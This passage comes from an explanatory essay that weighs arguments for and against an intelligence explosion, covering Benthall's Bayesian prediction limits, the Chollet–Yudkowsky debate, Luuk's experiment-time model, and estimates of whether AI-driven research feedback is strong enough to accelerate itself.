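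Thorstad is more persuasive about how little evidence his opponents offered. Chalmers claimed that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines. He supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing important. As Thorstad says, this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries left. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

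Bostrom gave more detailed reasons to expect low recalcitrance, including better hardware and the chance to train a machine on a whole library. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are likely but sees no reason to think they would be large enough, or last long enough, to produce a superintelligence. He also sees no evidence for the hope that one clever idea will be enough.

### Benthall on the need for data

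*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) also starts from Bostrom's formula. If a machine's optimization power and its recalcitrance both rise linearly with its intelligence, the two increases eventually cancel out and the machine improves at a steady rate, without an explosion. But steady growth can still produce a superintelligence. A machine that started at the level of the best human and gained that much ability again every ten years would be eleven times as able after a century.

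To find out whether recalcitrance really would rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which is part of nearly every intellectual task. He assumes that an ideal machine makes predictions using Bayes' rule:

P(*H* | *D*) = P(*D* | *H*) · P(*H*) / P(*D*)

P(*H*) is the probability the machine assigned to a hypothesis *H* before seeing the data *D*, and P(*H* | *D*) is the probability it should assign to *H* afterwards. P(*D* | *H*) is how likely the data would be if *H* were true, and P(*D*) is how likely the data were overall.

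For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. After three heads in a row, the probability that it has two heads rises to 8/9. No machine, however intelligent, can get a better answer without tossing the coin again.

Benthall considers four ways in which a machine could improve its predictions:

| What the machine improves | Upper limit | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
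| Accuracy of its calculations | A perfect calculation | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed | The limit of its hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Probabilities it starts with | The true ones | Infinite, because only data can improve them |
| Data | None | Unknown |

He concludes that a machine can't get much better at prediction just by rewriting its own program. It also needs faster hardware and better data, which it has to get from the outside world. If these become harder to get, its progress will slow.

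The coin example shows that he is right about the need for data. But even if recalcitrance is infinite at a limit, that limit may be far away, and exact calculation is usually infeasible. Just 300 yes-or-no facts have about 10^90 possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine has to approximate, so it may be able to improve its approximations a great deal before it has learned all it can from the data it already has.

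Benthall also leaves the recalcitrance of data unknown, so his argument doesn't show that it is high. It would be low for a machine that could easily collect data from the internet or from its own simulations, and high for one that had to wait for clinical trials.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet's 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", makes a broader argument than Thorstad's paper or Benthall's. He argues that a mind depends so much on its surroundings that nobody can make it far more intelligent by improving the brain alone. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Both essays begin with the No Free Lunch theorem, which doesn't settle the question because most of the problems it covers are ones nobody would ever meet. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Aaronson, who was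 annoyed by Chollet's use of the theorem but found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay.

Chollet observes that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world or solve all the great open problems. He thinks they would if a better brain were enough. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so we can learn little from the differences between people about a brain a hundred times larger or a million times faster. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that no primate can.

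This is a good answer to any attempt to infer the limits of intelligence from the range of human ability. It removes one reason for thinking that much larger or faster minds wouldn't achieve much more, but it doesn't show that they would.

Chollet's best argument is that civilization as a whole, rather than any individual, designs AI, using its books, computers and millions of researchers. No human brain could build a greater intelligence by itself, so he sees no reason to think a single AI could. Yudkowsky answers that one agent can sometimes outdo a large group. In 1999, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, with advice from chess masters. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, took three days to surpass everything human players had learned about Go.

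Go is an unusually favourable example because a program can play millions of practice games against itself and the rules determine who won. A machine that designed AI would have to train its designs to find out whether they worked, which can take weeks and be very expensive. But Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise either, because a future AI could use the same books and computers as we do, and developers could run many copies of it.

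In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) make a similar point to Chollet's by separating intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems, including with tools. Human intelligence has hardly changed in recorded history, while techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person, so they expect machines to take a long time to overtake human techne.

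The distinction is useful because Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and the performance of a person with a computer depends on both. But the wide range of human techne is only a weak reason to expect a slow transition. The length of the transition also depends on the speed of progress, and once a program can use a tool, its copies can use it immediately, while each person has to learn it separately.

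Chollet also argues that systems that improve themselves make roughly linear progress in practice, because bottlenecks appear. His main example is science, where he thinks physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky agrees that recent progress in science has been roughly linear, but he blames bureaucracy, and he cites the world economy as a system that has kept growing exponentially. He argues that when one resource became scarce, people found others and growth continued.

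The world economy is a clear counterexample to Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. But it has recently grown by only about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it about every 23 years, which is too slow to call an explosion. To argue for faster growth, Yudkowsky has to rely on how fast machines think. He guesses that if researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, and they had computers but could not do new physics or biology experiments, AI research might go fifty times faster. He gives no calculation for that figure.

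In his reply, Yudkowsky also points out that something bounded can still be dangerous. His example is a supernova, which has a finite temperature but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit. The example doesn't show that a self-improving machine would be similarly dangerous.

### Thinkism and the time that experiments take

Yudkowsky's guess allows for some delay from experiments. Kelly's objection to "thinkism" is that this delay may be most of the problem. Luuk (2026) turns this objection into a mathematical model in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*.

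In the model, an agent has a pool of hypotheses, and a fraction *q* of them would lead to progress. The agent picks one at a time to test. With probability *β*, it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is therefore

*β* + (1 − *β*)*q*

Luuk calls *β* the agent's intelligence. A more intelligent agent wastes fewer tests, but each test takes just as long. Suppose one agent has a *β* of 0.9 and another has 0.1. The more intelligent one makes progress faster by these amounts:

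| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 8.3 times |
| 0.1% | 8.9 times |

The speed-up can't exceed the ratio of the two agents' intelligence levels, however rare the productive hypotheses are. For levels of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is 9.

Luuk then simulated six situations in which discoveries build on earlier ones, with 100 runs for each setting. The agent with a *β* of 0.9 finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the one with 0.1. It was up to 55 times as fast as an agent with 0.009 and up to 82 times as fast as one with 0.0009. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory, even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 when tests were quick. The more intelligent agent also lost much of its lead when some steps needed permission, because it had to wait as long as any other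 agent.

Luuk sees a dilemma here for people who expect rapid progress. If most hypotheses are productive, intelligence makes little difference. If few are, it makes a large difference, but the tests that remain still take time. He accepts that progress could be fast where tests are quick, as they often are with software.

The model describes Kelly's worry well, but it can't show that intelligence has a limit, because Luuk assumes one. He puts intelligence on a scale from 0 to 1, where going above 1 would make no real difference. The cap on the speed-up depends on where people are on that scale. If we are at 0.1, nothing can be more than ten times as fast as we are, while at 0.001 the cap is a thousand times. Luuk chose 0.1 to represent a regular agent, but nobody has measured the human value.

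Luuk's agents also can't design better experiments. In the guessing game with 1,024 rules, the best learner was quick because each of its questions ruled out half of the remaining rules. Luuk's perfect agent saves time only by knowing which hypothesis to test. Real scientists also save time by running experiments in parallel, or by inventing instruments that shorten an experiment from a month to an hour. A superintelligence could do more of this, though some experiments would still take a long time, such as testing whether a drug is safe to take for ten years.

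### How strong the feedback is now

AI research is largely software, so self-improvement may depend less on slow laboratories than nuclear fusion does. Its experiments are training runs, which need computing power and sometimes weeks of waiting. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for AI progress to accelerate by itself. They study this loop:

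1. Better algorithms make AI more capable.
2. More capable AI speeds up research.
3. Faster research leads to better algorithms.

If a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads, through the loop, to a further improvement of more than 1%, progress keeps accelerating even if developers add no researchers or computing power, but the effect fades if the further improvement is less than 1%. This is the same threshold as *r* = 1 in the growth model.

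Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. From past data, they estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. They also estimate that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% better. So for the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points has to increase research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point.

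The best available evidence suggests less than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, in which case the true increase per point is lower.

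At 9%, each 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further improvement of about 0.6%, that one to another of 0.36%, and so on. Including the original 1%, these shrinking gains add up to about 2.5%. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore more than double the effect of every improvement that people make.

These numbers are very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using that rate in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which puts the 9% above it. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the group call their calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect the strength of the loop to change. In the paper, the group says the loop has probably been getting stronger, since the step from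 GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may later fall back below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training a model involves two processes that each take half the time, and AI can speed up only one of them, training can't become more than twice as fast. A shortage of computing power or good data could also end the acceleration. How far AI gets before progress slows would depend on which parts of the research it can improve, and by how much.

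There is some direct evidence about which improvements AI can make. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and several researchers have remarked that such agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each 1% gain had taken them about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each. According to The Decoder, AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest so far. METR's test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but a self-improving AI would eventually face the same situation.

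AI companies report much larger effects on their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from people writing all the code in 2021 to AI agents writing whole files by 2026. By Anthropic's count, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the company's comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic has an interest in these results.

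A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Spending that much suggests that the company finds the tools useful. But spending and lines of code measure only activity. An AI could write all of a company's code without speeding up its research much if most of the research time went on waiting for training runs. To tell whether the self-improvement loop is getting stronger, we would need to know how much faster algorithms improve when researchers get a better model. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish data that would help measure this.

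The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become much better at writing code and improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, without improving as fast at tasks where success is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near future than an acceleration across all tasks. Since Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains, a narrow acceleration would not produce superintelligence unless the improved machines also found better ways to learn the rest.
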